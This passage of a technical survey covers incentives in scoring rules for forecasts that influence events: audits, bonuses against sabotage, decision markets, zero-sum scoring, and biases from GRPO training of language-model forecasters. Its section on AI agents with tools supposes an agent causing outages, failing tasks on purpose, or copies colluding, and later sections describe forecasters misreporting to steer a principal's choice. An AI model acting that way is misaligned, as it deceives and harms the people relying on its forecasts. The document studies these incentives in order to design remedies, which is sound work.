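Heitzig instead proposes that the system report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct even if readers act on only part of it. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how readers respond, this set is an interval. One end is the event's probability if the system publishes no forecast. The other is the fixed point the system would reach by repeatedly publishing a forecast and replacing it with the resulting probability.

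In the bank example, a starting chance of 30% would lead down to 10%, so the system would report a range of 10% to 30%. If the starting chance were 70%, it would report 70% to 90%. The system can't choose the outcome because the rule fixes its answer in advance.

But the system has to estimate how people would respond to many possible answers, and people may find a wide interval of little use. Heitzig also notes that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to obtaining sets of probabilities. The proposal therefore specifies what the system should report but provides no score that would lead the system to report it.

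### Audits and repeated outcomes

Chan considers whether a principal could deter misreports with audits. In the model, the expert has a chance of failing an audit, which rises with the squared distance between the report and the probability before the forecast. Failure carries a penalty. For the central example, let the expected penalty be

(k/2) × (p − 0.6)²,

where k combines the likelihood of detection with the size of the penalty. The best report under the Brier score is then

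0.6 + 0.08 / (k + 0.4).

Without audits, k is zero and the expert reports 80%. With k = 7.6, it reports 61%, and with k = 79.6, it reports 60.1%. It never reports exactly 60%, no matter how large the penalty is, because both the penalty and the loss from inaccuracy are negligible for very small misreports. Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper rule in this model, unless the initial probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

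Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary and auditing it, instead of paying it based on its score. The expert then no longer has a stake in the event, and its report affects its payoff only through the audit, so it does best to report exactly 60%.

This remedy requires already knowing a lot about the event. Chan points out that an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports implicitly uses the true probability, and that a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. An auditor of a human expert might find the expert's real estimate in internal documents. Chan leaves open how an audit would penalize an algorithm. A developer can easily subtract a penalty from an AI system's reward during training, but she still needs a trustworthy estimate to compare with the report, and having one would leave her with less need for the forecast.

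The audits also compare the report with the event's probability before anyone published a forecast. In the central example, that probability happens to equal the fixed point. In Chan's election example, the audit would require the expert to report 90%, but publishing that forecast would leave the candidate with a 64% chance, making the forecast 26 points too high.

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require the principal to know the probability in advance. She penalises only inaccuracy and removes the reward for predictability. To do this, she needs at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, as when a clinic gives the same forecast to many similar patients. If the event happens in a fraction r of n cases after a forecast of p, the penalty is

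(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in r. The penalty therefore equals (p − f(p))² on average, even with only two cases. In the central example, a report of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.0144 and a report of 60% has an expected penalty of zero, so the accurate report is best. More cases make the penalty less noisy but do not change the incentive.

In the bank example, the expected penalty would be zero for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecaster would no longer gain by making the outcome more predictable, but any other preference, however slight, could determine which of the three it reports. The principal would also struggle to apply the penalty, because she would observe only one outcome for the bank. She would need other banks whose depositors respond to the same forecast in the same way, and whose runs do not affect one another.

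Another option is to spread influence across many forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader in a prediction market has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point. A trader who can barely move the price has little to gain by using it to influence the event. That protection would weaken if many traders were copies of one AI model that valued their combined profit, since together they could move the price substantially.

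## Forecasters who can act on the event

A published forecast can change an event because people respond to it. Some forecasters can also change the event directly, for example by breaking something they have predicted will fail. They can do this even if nobody reads the forecast, so the principal can't prevent it by keeping the forecast secret.

Suppose a company asks an engineer for the probability that a server will stay up all weekend. He believes it is 90%, so an honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.09. If he can cause an outage, he can report 0%, shut the server down and score 0. He would also score 0 by making the server perfectly reliable and reporting 100%, but breaking a server is usually easier.

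Fear of this incentive helped end the Policy Analysis Market, a set of prediction markets planned by the US defence research agency DARPA. The media caricatured it as "terrorism futures", according to *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014). Members of Congress worried that terrorists would have more reason to attack if they could bet on attacks. In July 2003, the Defense Department cancelled the project a day after senators publicly denounced it.

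### Paying for the good outcome

The company can remove the engineer's incentive by adding a bonus of 1 whenever the server stays up. His expected reward for honesty is then 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, while sabotage still earns 0. The bonus doesn't depend on his report, so the rule remains strictly proper. If he reports p, he receives 2p − p² if the server stays up and −p² if it goes down. The first amount is larger by 2p, so he never gains from an outage, whatever he reports.

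A smaller bonus may be enough. If the engineer believes the server will stay up with probability q, his expected reward for honesty with a bonus of a is aq − q(1 − q). Sabotage is therefore unprofitable when a is at least 1 − q, or 0.1 if q is 90%. The same bonus deters partial sabotage, because his expected reward is a convex function of the server's chance of staying up. Lowering that chance part of the way can't earn him more than the better of leaving it alone and lowering it to zero.

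The table gives the smallest sufficient bonus for several beliefs.

| Belief that the server will stay up | Bonus needed, Brier | Bonus needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.25 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5.60 |

Under the Brier score, a bonus of 1 is large enough whatever the forecaster believes. Under the logarithmic score, no finite bonus is large enough for every belief, because the required bonus grows without limit as the good outcome becomes less likely.

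*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the principal, and characterises all the proper scoring rules with this property. For a yes-or-no event, the condition is that G, the convex function that gives an honest forecaster's expected reward, never falls as the principal's preferred outcome becomes more likely. The bonus of 1 turns the Brier score's G into q², which meets this condition.

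With three or more outcomes, a principal may have to give up strict properness. Suppose a server can be fast, slow or down, which is worth 2, 1 or 0 to the company. The company is equally happy with a server that is certain to be slow, one that has an even chance of being fast or down, and one halfway between these, with a 50% chance of slow, 25% of fast and 25% of down. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected reward G is strictly convex, so it is lower in the halfway case than in at least one of the other two. An engineer who could move the server from the halfway case to the one with the higher expected reward would do so even if this made the company slightly worse off.

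This argument assumes the engineer can bring about any combination of probabilities. If all he can do is cause outages, the company can keep a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score and add a large enough bonus if no outage occurs. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to forecasters whose actions are restricted in this way, and to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain.

Their model also leaves out anything the forecaster could gain beyond the mechanism's payments, as Boutilier (2011) points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. If a competitor would pay the engineer 0.45 for an outage, the company would have to raise the bonus from 0.1 to 0.6 to deter him when his belief is 90%.

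The more serious limitation is that the principal has to know which outcomes are good. A bonus for releasing a product on time gives an engineer a reason to hide a defect that should have delayed the release. If the organiser of an election forecast pays a bonus for one candidate's victory, forecasters have a reason to help that candidate.

### Sabotage with several forecasters

A market scoring rule rewards each forecaster with the new score minus the old one, so a bonus built into the score cancels out and has no effect.

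A market can also reward sabotage far more than separate scoring does. Suppose the market uses the Brier score and the price implies a 90% chance of no outage. A trader who agrees with the price has nothing to gain by trading honestly. If he moves the price to 0% and causes an outage, he gains 0.81, the difference between his score of 0 and the previous price's score of −0.81. Under separate scoring, the same sabotage improves his expected score by only 0.09. In an LMSR market with a scaling number of $100, he could earn up to $230. His gain from sabotage grows with the other traders' confidence that there will be no outage.

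Zero-sum scoring, which Hudson proposed for forecasters whose reports influence events, has the same weakness. Suppose two engineers forecast whether the server will stay up, and each receives their own Brier score minus the other's. If one of them causes an outage and both expect it, both report 0% and neither gains anything. Zero-sum scoring therefore removes the incentive to make the world more predictable for everyone. But if the saboteur keeps his plan secret and the other engineer reports 90%, the saboteur gains 0.81, as in the market.

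An engineer who reports honestly can still end up with a reason to sabotage the server. Suppose two honest engineers report a 90% and a 60% chance that the server stays up. The first receives 0.15 if it stays up and loses 0.45 if it goes down, and the second receives the opposite. The second engineer is now 0.60 better off if there is an outage, even though he thinks one is unlikely. In general, the gap between each engineer's two possible scores is twice the difference between their reports. Zero-sum scoring thus gives forecasters who disagree opposing incentives to influence the event.

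To remove these incentives, the principal has to pay each forecaster a bonus that the others' payments do not cancel, which gets expensive. With ten forecasters, separate Brier scores and a bonus of 1 each, she could pay up to 10. A market scoring rule based on the Brier score and starting at 50% would cost her at most 0.25, however many people traded. Shi and colleagues prove that this overpayment is unavoidable. With n forecasters, the worst-case cost of any principal-aligned mechanism is proportional to n times the cost of a mechanism without this protection.

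She could save money by dividing every payment by ten, but then each forecaster would have a tenth of the incentive to be accurate. In an erratum to the paper, Shi and colleagues say that a rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed report, there is some belief under which honesty would earn at least c more than that report. For the Brier score c is 0.25, because someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25 worse than an honest forecaster when the outcome is certain.

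Another option is to allow bets only in favour of the good outcome. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) similarly concludes that experts who advise on a project should not be able to profit from its failure, so they must not be able to bet against it. In an ordinary prediction market, however, this ban would stop traders from correcting a price that was too high.

### When traders decide the result together

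In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study what happens when all the people who determine an event can also bet on it. Their model is based on an experiment in which students traded on the ratings students would give their instructors.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a positive or negative opinion of an instructor. Alice and then Bob make one trade each in a market on the share of positive votes the instructor will receive, and then they both vote. The share can be 0%, 50% or 100%. The market opens at 50% and uses a quadratic scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score.

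If Alice raises the price, she does best to vote positive, whatever she thinks of the instructor and whatever Bob does. Bob can infer this from her trade, so he knows that the share of positive votes will be 100% if he votes positive and 50% if he votes negative. He chooses one of these results and moves the price to it, earning the square of the distance he moves it. He therefore earns more by choosing 100% if Alice left the price below 75%, and 50% if she left it above that.

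Alice therefore stops at 75%, and Bob moves the price to 100%. Both vote positive. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625, which add up to the most the principal can lose. The closing price is exactly right, so a principal who checked only the market's accuracy would not notice that the votes no longer reflect what Alice and Bob think of the instructor.

Alice's plan is riskier if Bob might not trade, because the model assumes that he then votes honestly. But even a small chance that he will trade can be enough for her to follow it. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's opinion is positive, she stops the price at 75% as long as he is more than about 5% likely to trade. If he is less likely than that to trade, she sets the price to the share she actually expects, which makes the price informative.

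Some markets have this structure by design. Chakraborty and Das mention Augur, a blockchain prediction market in which participants called reporters vote on what happened. Their votes determine who gets paid, and the reporters can bet on the same markets.

### Making sabotage costly

The models so far assume that the forecaster loses nothing by sabotaging the outcome. If the engineer expected to lose more than 0.09 by causing an outage, through extra work or the risk of punishment, separate Brier scores would give him no reason to cause one, even without a bonus.

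In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) analyse a case where actions have costs. Two employees choose between high and low effort on a project in each round, and trade in a market on whether it will succeed. If high effort has a net cost or a net reward within a certain range, both employees trade honestly and work as hard as they would without the market. If the two levels of effort cost the same, they may shirk and misreport. The proof assumes that each employee treats the other as myopic.

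This is reassuring about markets inside companies, where slacking off can damage a career and the bets are usually small, but less so when the stakes are high or sabotage is hard to trace. If a trader can make $230 from an outage and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2,300 to deter them.

### Insiders in real markets

*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes several suspicious episodes on Polymarket. In the hours before the US and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, six newly created accounts bet on the strikes at prices as low as 10 cents a share and together made about $1.2 million. Similar episodes occurred around Google's annual search rankings and several OpenAI product launches. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket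 Bets on Audit Clients*).

These cases suggest that some people knew about an event in advance, but they are not evidence that anyone changed an event to win a bet. An auditor, for example, can profit from seeing a client's results early without altering them.

But the two kinds of power often come with the same job. Chakraborty and Das give as examples a referee, a congressional staffer who can influence a vote, and a software engineer who can delay a release. Nechepurenko finds that the documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket typically involve questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. An insider who had bet against such an event might need to delay it by only a day.

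Trading records alone would not show whether a trader had caused an event or merely heard about it. Nechepurenko cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that suspicious traders made about $143 million on Polymarket over two years. Mitts and Ofir looked for large, well-timed and profitable bets concentrated on one side of a question, and both kinds of trader would leave that pattern.

### AI agents with tools

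An AI model that only answers questions can influence events only through its answers. An agent that can run code, send messages or spend money is in the engineer's position. If a company uses one agent to manage its servers and also scores that agent's forecasts of outages, the agent has both an incentive and the ability to cause one.

Forecasts about the agent's own work carry the same risk, since an agent can nearly always fail on purpose. Suppose it believes it has a 70% chance of finishing a task. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.21, while reporting 0% and giving up scores 0. A reward of at least 0.3 for finishing the task removes this incentive. Developers who already reward agents for completing tasks may therefore be offering a large enough reward without having planned it, provided they don't give the forecast too much weight.

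Unlike a human employee, an AI agent has no career to lose, but its developer can punish sabotage by subtracting a penalty from its reward. The developer can also record every command the agent runs, which makes sabotage easier to detect than it would be with an employee, as long as someone can tell a harmful command from an honest mistake.

The experiments on AI forecasters in earlier sections provide little evidence on whether agents would behave this way. Galanis and Begin and colleagues used questions whose answers the traders could not change, and models in ForecastBench only submit probabilities. A direct test would need to score an agent's forecast and also let the agent change the outcome.

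A developer can avoid much of the risk by having one model run the servers and another forecast the outages. This separation fails if both models value their combined reward, because the first can then cause whatever the second predicted.

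## Forecasts used to choose between actions

Principals often want forecasts to help them make a decision. A company that can hire only one of two developers wants to know how likely each would be to finish a project on time. It needs *conditional forecasts*, predictions of what would happen if it took each action. Hanson proposed *decision markets* for this purpose in 1999. Traders bet on the result of each action in a separate market. The principal then takes the action whose market has the best price and cancels the bets on the others.

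Conditional forecasts can also be accurate where any single forecast would make itself wrong. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in the Covid example, no single forecast is accurate, and the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care. But the conditional forecasts "90% without extra care, 20% with it" are accurate whatever the hospital does.

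Boeken and colleagues prove when this works. A principal who knows only what can influence what cannot be sure that an accurate conditional forecast exists unless the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. A patient who gave up hope after hearing a grim forecast would break the first condition. Vague actions cause a similar problem. Hudson describes a diner who asks which restaurant she would enjoy but not which dish to order. A forecaster could predict that she will dislike the food, which would lead her to order something cheap and make the prediction come true.

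### Only the chosen action counts

The principal can check a conditional forecast only for the action she takes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25% chance. The principal takes whichever action has the better forecast, and the forecaster receives the logarithmic score for that action.

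If the forecaster is honest, the principal takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it reports 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, she takes action 2, and the expected score rises to

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

If the principal checked the forecaster's record, she would find nothing wrong, because the forecast of 25% is right and nobody tests the forecast of 20%. But the lie has halved her chance of a good outcome.

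The hospital faces the same problem. The forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting 90% without extra care and a higher probability with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.09, compared with −0.16 if it reports honestly.

In both cases, the forecaster prefers the action whose outcome is easier to predict, so it would even choose an action that is almost certain to fail over one with an even chance of success. Othman and Sandholm prove that if the principal always takes the action with the most favorable forecast, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single forecaster a strict incentive to lead her to the right action and forecast its result honestly.

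Under other decision rules, even the forecast that the principal checks may be false. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example with the same probabilities and the Brier score. Honest forecasts lead to action 1 and an expected score of −0.25. Reporting 40% for both actions leads to action 2 and an expected score of −0.21, although the forecast for action 2 is 15 percentage points too high.

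Decision markets give forecasters another motive to misreport. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a company that uses market prices to choose between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, but a trader believes that A's chance is 70%. She can profit from correcting A's price only if the company hires A, because trades on the rejected developer are cancelled. She can therefore raise A's price to 70% and push B's below that, so that the company hires the worse developer and her false trade on B is cancelled. In an LMSR market with a liquidity parameter of $100, her expected profit from correcting A's price is $2.16.

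### Choosing at random

If every action has some chance of being taken, every forecast may face a test. Chen and colleagues propose that the principal choose at random, with probabilities that can depend on the forecasts, and pay

score of the forecast for the chosen action / probability of choosing that action.

Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action with a probability of 90% and the other with a probability of 10%. The forecast for the less likely action is then scored only one time in ten, but that score is multiplied by ten. The forecaster's expected reward is therefore the sum of its expected scores for both actions, whichever one she favours. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts give an expected reward of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 20% for action 1 lowers this to −1.479, because that false forecast is now sometimes scored too.

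Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the final forecasts rule out one action. Two traders who disagree only about that action then expect the same reward from any given report, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

To get this honesty, the principal must sometimes take a bad action, which in the example lowers her chance of a good outcome from 50% to 47.5%. She could reduce the probability of taking the worse action to 1%, but she would then have to multiply the score for that action by 100. In an LMSR market that opens at 50% with a scaling number of $100, this raises her maximum loss on the action from $69 to $6,931. The maximum loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

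A fixed budget therefore determines how much she must randomize. With $1,000 and ten such markets, all ending close to certainty, each action needs a probability of at least about 7%, which leaves at most 38% for the best action.

Forecasters also have to believe that the principal will stick to the lottery. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who knows which developer is faster cannot credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one. Building the lottery into an AI training program makes the commitment easier, but Hudson points out that very small probabilities then require very large amounts of training data. Some actions may also be too harmful to take with even a small probability.

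*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) reports a small test of the approach. Wang and Pfeiffer used these scores to train simulated agents whose information was spread among them. The agents learned to solve a decision problem in which a learner sees the result of only the action taken.

According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a principal can sometimes strictly reward honesty without choosing at random if the forecasters report simultaneously and cannot see one another's reports. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about the other reports means that each forecaster has to allow for the possibility that any report it makes will matter.

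### Paying with a share of the result

A principal can instead give the forecaster a fixed share of her profit, so that it wants her to take the most profitable action. But a fixed share does not reward the forecaster for an accurate forecast, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve part of this problem by selling shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays $1 if the outcome is good, and the price rises steadily from $0 for the first share to $1 for the hundredth. A forecaster that recommends action 1 buys 50 shares, because it expects 50 cents from each share and any more would cost more than that. It pays $12.50 and expects to receive $25, for a profit of $12.50. If it recommends action 2, it buys 25 shares and expects a profit of $3.13, so it recommends the better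 action, and the number of shares it buys reveals the probability of success. For a yes-or-no outcome, this payment is a rescaled version of the Brier score with the bonus that deters sabotage.

With more than two possible outcomes, the principal learns less. A project certain to earn $1 million has the same expected profit as one with an even chance of earning nothing or $2 million, so the forecaster buys the same number of shares in either. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that always leads to the best recommendation can strictly reward accuracy only about the recommended action's expected value. Any extra reward for predicting the exact outcome could tempt the forecaster to recommend a slightly worse but more predictable project.

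Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can add such a reward if she knows that no two actions are nearly equal in value. With utility and accuracy both measured from 0 to 1, she pays

utility + Δ × accuracy score,

where Δ is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions.

For example, suppose a risky action has a 30% chance of an outcome worth 0, a 30% chance of one worth 0.5 and a 40% chance of one worth 1, giving an expected utility of 0.55. A safe action always produces the outcome worth 0.5. Under a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, honest forecasts have an expected accuracy of 0.67 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. If Δ is 0.04, the forecaster gets a higher expected reward by recommending the risky action (0.577 against 0.540). If Δ is 0.2, which is larger than the gap of 0.05 between the actions' expected utilities, it gets a higher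 expected reward by recommending the safe action (0.700 against 0.684).

Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only inaccuracy when forecasts influence events. This requires repeated cases, but the principal does not have to state her utility. It removes the forecaster's reward for choosing predictable actions, but the forecaster can still mislead her without being penalized. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expected penalty is zero whether the forecaster is honest or understates action 1 and describes action 2 accurately.

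Paying experts in shares of profit can be expensive for the principal. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that if she doesn't know what the experts' research costs, she gets the best worst-case guarantee by giving each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of her profit. She would keep half of the profit with one expert and a tenth with nine. The experts may also have to pay her if the project loses money.

A developer doesn't pay for an AI model's training rewards out of her profit, but she still has to express what she wants as a number. Hudson objects that this is often difficult and may fail when an outcome changes the developer's preferences or her ability to report them. For example, a model rewarded for her reported satisfaction would have a reason to recommend actions that make her easier to please.

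### Scoring forecasters against one another

Hudson's own proposal needs neither a lottery nor a numerical statement of what the principal wants. At least two forecasters submit a forecast for every action. After the principal takes action a and sees the outcome, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ) − [sum of s(pⱼ,ₐ) over the other forecasters j] / (n − 1).

Here pᵢ,ₐ is forecaster i's forecast for the chosen action, s is its score under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, and n is the number of forecasters. This applies zero-sum scoring to the one forecast the principal can check. Hudson also allows an added amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. The principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it, then takes the action that looks best.

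Suppose two forecasters both know the probabilities in Othman and Sandholm's example. If the principal takes action 2 instead of action 1, an honest forecaster's logarithmic score rises by 0.131. Its rival's score rises by the same amount, so the change gives neither an advantage over the other.

In Hudson's proof, an honest forecaster can always expect a reward of at least zero, because no rival can have a better expected score than a forecaster that reports the true probabilities, whichever action the principal takes. The rewards add up to zero, so every forecaster must expect exactly zero in any equilibrium. Hudson then shows that if the forecasters mislead the principal, at least one of them could expect more than zero by becoming honest.

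Two forecasters might both overstate the worse action's chance of success. Suppose they both report 60% for action 2, the worse one, so the principal takes it. If one forecaster switches to its honest estimate of 25%, the principal still takes action 2 because the other reports 60%, and the switch raises the honest forecaster's expected score by 0.253.

Both forecasters might also report too low a probability for the better action, such as 20% for action 1, so that the principal takes action 2. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 50%, she takes action 1, and that forecaster expects to gain 0.223. So in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it.

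Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, but some scoring rules limit how wrong they can be. Suppose one forecaster reports only 1% for action 2. Under the logarithmic score, its rival could expect to gain 0.455 by reporting 51%, which would lead the principal to take action 2. A false report of 10% could persist, because the rival would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from the other's error. Under the Brier score, even a report of 0% could persist.

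A principal who needs honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among those she is willing to take. Unlike in the method of Chen and colleagues, she can leave out catastrophic actions.

She may also not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. Hudson proves that a decision maker with two forecasters can average their forecasts instead, if she maximises expected utility or has preferences with a similar structure. With three or more forecasters, a single honest one may be unable to move the average far enough to correct the others.

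The method remains practical when there are many possible actions. The principal can ask for forecasts about two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 actions. Hudson also describes a shortcut in which a separate forecaster predicts which action the principal will choose. She then needs only one comparison, between that action and all the others.

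Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that provides these incentives must have the zero-sum form above. Hudson concludes that the incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The theorem does not rule out the other remedies, which use information that a symmetric rule does not use, such as the probability of each choice or the principal's utility.

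### When forecasters know different things

Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If some do not, a forecaster can again profit by steering the principal. Suppose both forecasters know that action 1 has a 50% chance of success, but only one knows that action 2 has a 45% chance, and the other reports 10%.

If the informed forecaster is honest, the principal takes action 1 and neither forecaster gains anything. If it reports 51% for action 2, she takes that action instead. Under the Brier score, its expected gain is then 0.35² − 0.06² = 0.119, because its error is much smaller than its rival's. Like the trader who got the worse developer hired, it can gain from what it knows only if the principal takes the action it knows more about.

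This makes the method less useful for combining different sources of information. It works best when the forecasters have the same evidence, but then a second forecaster adds little except the incentive for honesty. Copies of one AI model can easily have the same evidence, but the incentive disappears if they share one policy and optimize for their combined reward.

The table compares what a principal gets from each remedy if forecasters act alone and the assumptions hold.

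| Remedy | Honest about the chosen action? | Honest about the others? | What the principal must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with reweighted scores | Yes | Yes | Some bad choices and large payments |
| Shares at a rising price | Expected value only | No | Stating her utility as a number |
| Utility plus a small accuracy score | Yes | No | Also knowing the smallest gap between actions |
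| Penalty for inaccuracy alone | Yes | No | Repeated cases, and no protection against misdirection |
| Zero-sum scoring | Yes | Within limits | Several forecasters with the same information |

### Training a forecaster not to steer

In Hudson's simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, a randomly generated neural network used eight variables describing the situation to set the true probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated principal with random preferences chose an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions whose forecasts it preferred.

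Hudson trained the forecasting model on the logarithmic score for the action taken. Each training update accounted for how a change in the forecasts would change the principal's choice, so ordinary scoring directly rewarded the model for steering her choice. In the two zero-sum versions, the model competed against either an exact copy of its own forecast or a dropout variant of it.

| Training | Accuracy for actions taken | Accuracy across all actions | Principal's utility |
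|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Zero-sum, either version | Improved, but less | Improved | Kept rising to a higher level |

The differences between ordinary and zero-sum training were statistically significant. They also show that a forecaster's record can be misleading, since a developer who compared these models only on forecasts she could check would have preferred the one that served the principal worst.

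Under ordinary scoring, when the model forecast an action's outcome inaccurately, training pushed it to steer the principal away from that action. Training also discouraged corrections that would have made her more likely to choose the action, so the forecast stayed inaccurate.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had learned to steer and tried three ways to remove the behaviour. The first two were the versions of zero-sum training. The third stopped the updates from accounting for the principal's choice, which is like training on historical data that the model cannot influence.

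This third approach had almost the same effect as competition against an exact copy, because the two produce nearly identical updates. Competition between two different forecasts removed steering fastest and also led to higher accuracy and higher utility for the principal. Its advantage was statistically significant over the historical-style training but not over competition against an exact copy.

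Hudson suspects that the small differences between forecasts helped because they gave the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get the disputed action chosen. The same incentive can mislead a principal when forecasters have unequal information. In training, however, it leads to neglected actions being chosen again, so the model can learn from their outcomes.

The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors or first trained the model on historical data. But the main experiments did not test the central theorem directly. The theorem assumes that the principal always takes the action that looks best, while the simulated principal chose at random, with some chance of taking each action. Dropout also only partly tests unequal information, because it makes two forecasts differ at random. A forecaster with private evidence knows something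 its rival does not and can plan around the rival's mistake.

Hudson's training method also made steering unusually easy to learn, because the updates reflected exactly how the model's forecasts affected the principal. This makes the success of zero-sum scoring more impressive, but leaves open how often a forecaster would learn to steer under the training methods developers normally use.

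## Training language models with scoring rules as rewards

Developers can train a forecasting model on events that have already happened. The model receives a question and evidence from before the outcome was known, reasons about them and outputs a probability. A program scores this probability against the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, or the minimum of −1 if the answer contained no readable probability. They later added 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 test questions, their best model had an average squared error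 of 0.190 when they combined seven answers per question. The error was 0.215 for the same model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market price.

### Which premises hold

Training on past events automatically satisfies the premise that the forecaster does not influence the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains models on questions that are still open and rewards them once the outcome is known. The premise then holds only if nothing the model says or does affects the event.

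The assumption that only one report counts holds if the model sees each question once. The assumption that the forecaster gains only from its score depends on what else the developers reward. A penalty for unreadable answers is harmless, because a model can state any probability in a readable form. Turtel and colleagues could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. If the program judging quality gave higher scores to explanations of confident forecasts, the bonus would encourage the model to exaggerate its confidence.

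Whether the forecaster maximises its expected score now depends on the training procedure. Past events have fixed outcomes, so the expected score is an average over many questions. If the event happens in 70% of cases with similar evidence, a report of 70% has the best average score, but a worse report can score better in a single case. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of forecasting whether a die will show a six. If it does, a report of 100% scores better than the correct report of one in six. Over many rolls, the correct report has an average Brier score of −0.14, compared with −0.83 for a report of 100%. Training therefore has to weight the rewards from different outcomes in the right proportions, which one common method fails to do.

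### How a training method can undo a proper rule

GRPO takes a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer.

Suppose the evidence supports 70%, and the model gives two answers, 70% and 80%. The table shows the result for the exaggerated answer under the Brier score.

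| Result for the 80% answer | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the mean | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Exaggerating raises the score more often than it lowers it, but the losses are three times as large as the gains. With the subtraction alone, training therefore discourages the exaggerated answer on average. The division removes this difference in size, so training reinforces the exaggerated answer instead. When there are only two answers, the division preserves only their ranking, as in a contest with a prize for the best score.

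Subtracting the mean reward does no harm because it leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that, with G answers in a group, it only multiplies that update by 1 − 1/G.

To see what the division does in general, let q be the probability that the evidence supports. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the answers' scores if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. For a large group of answers based on the same evidence, the average result for a report p is approximately

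q × [S(p, 1) − mean₁] / σ₁ + (1 − q) × [S(p, 0) − mean₀] / σ₀,

where mean₁ and mean₀ are the group's mean scores in the two cases. The division has replaced the weights q and 1 − q with q/σ₁ and (1 − q)/σ₀. A proper rule therefore favours the report

(q/σ₁) / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀].

If q is 0.7, σ₁ is 0.1 and σ₀ is 0.2, the weights are 7 and 1.5, and the target becomes 7/8.5, or about 0.82. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) worked out this bias for yes-or-no events, and Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of outcomes.

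The standard deviations differ because a proper rule penalizes a confident forecast heavily when it is wrong. If the model's reports cluster around 80%, raising one by a percentage point improves its Brier score by about 0.004 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.016 if it does not. The scores therefore vary four times as much when the event does not happen. For reports clustered tightly around p, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is p/(1 − p) under any smooth, strictly proper rule.

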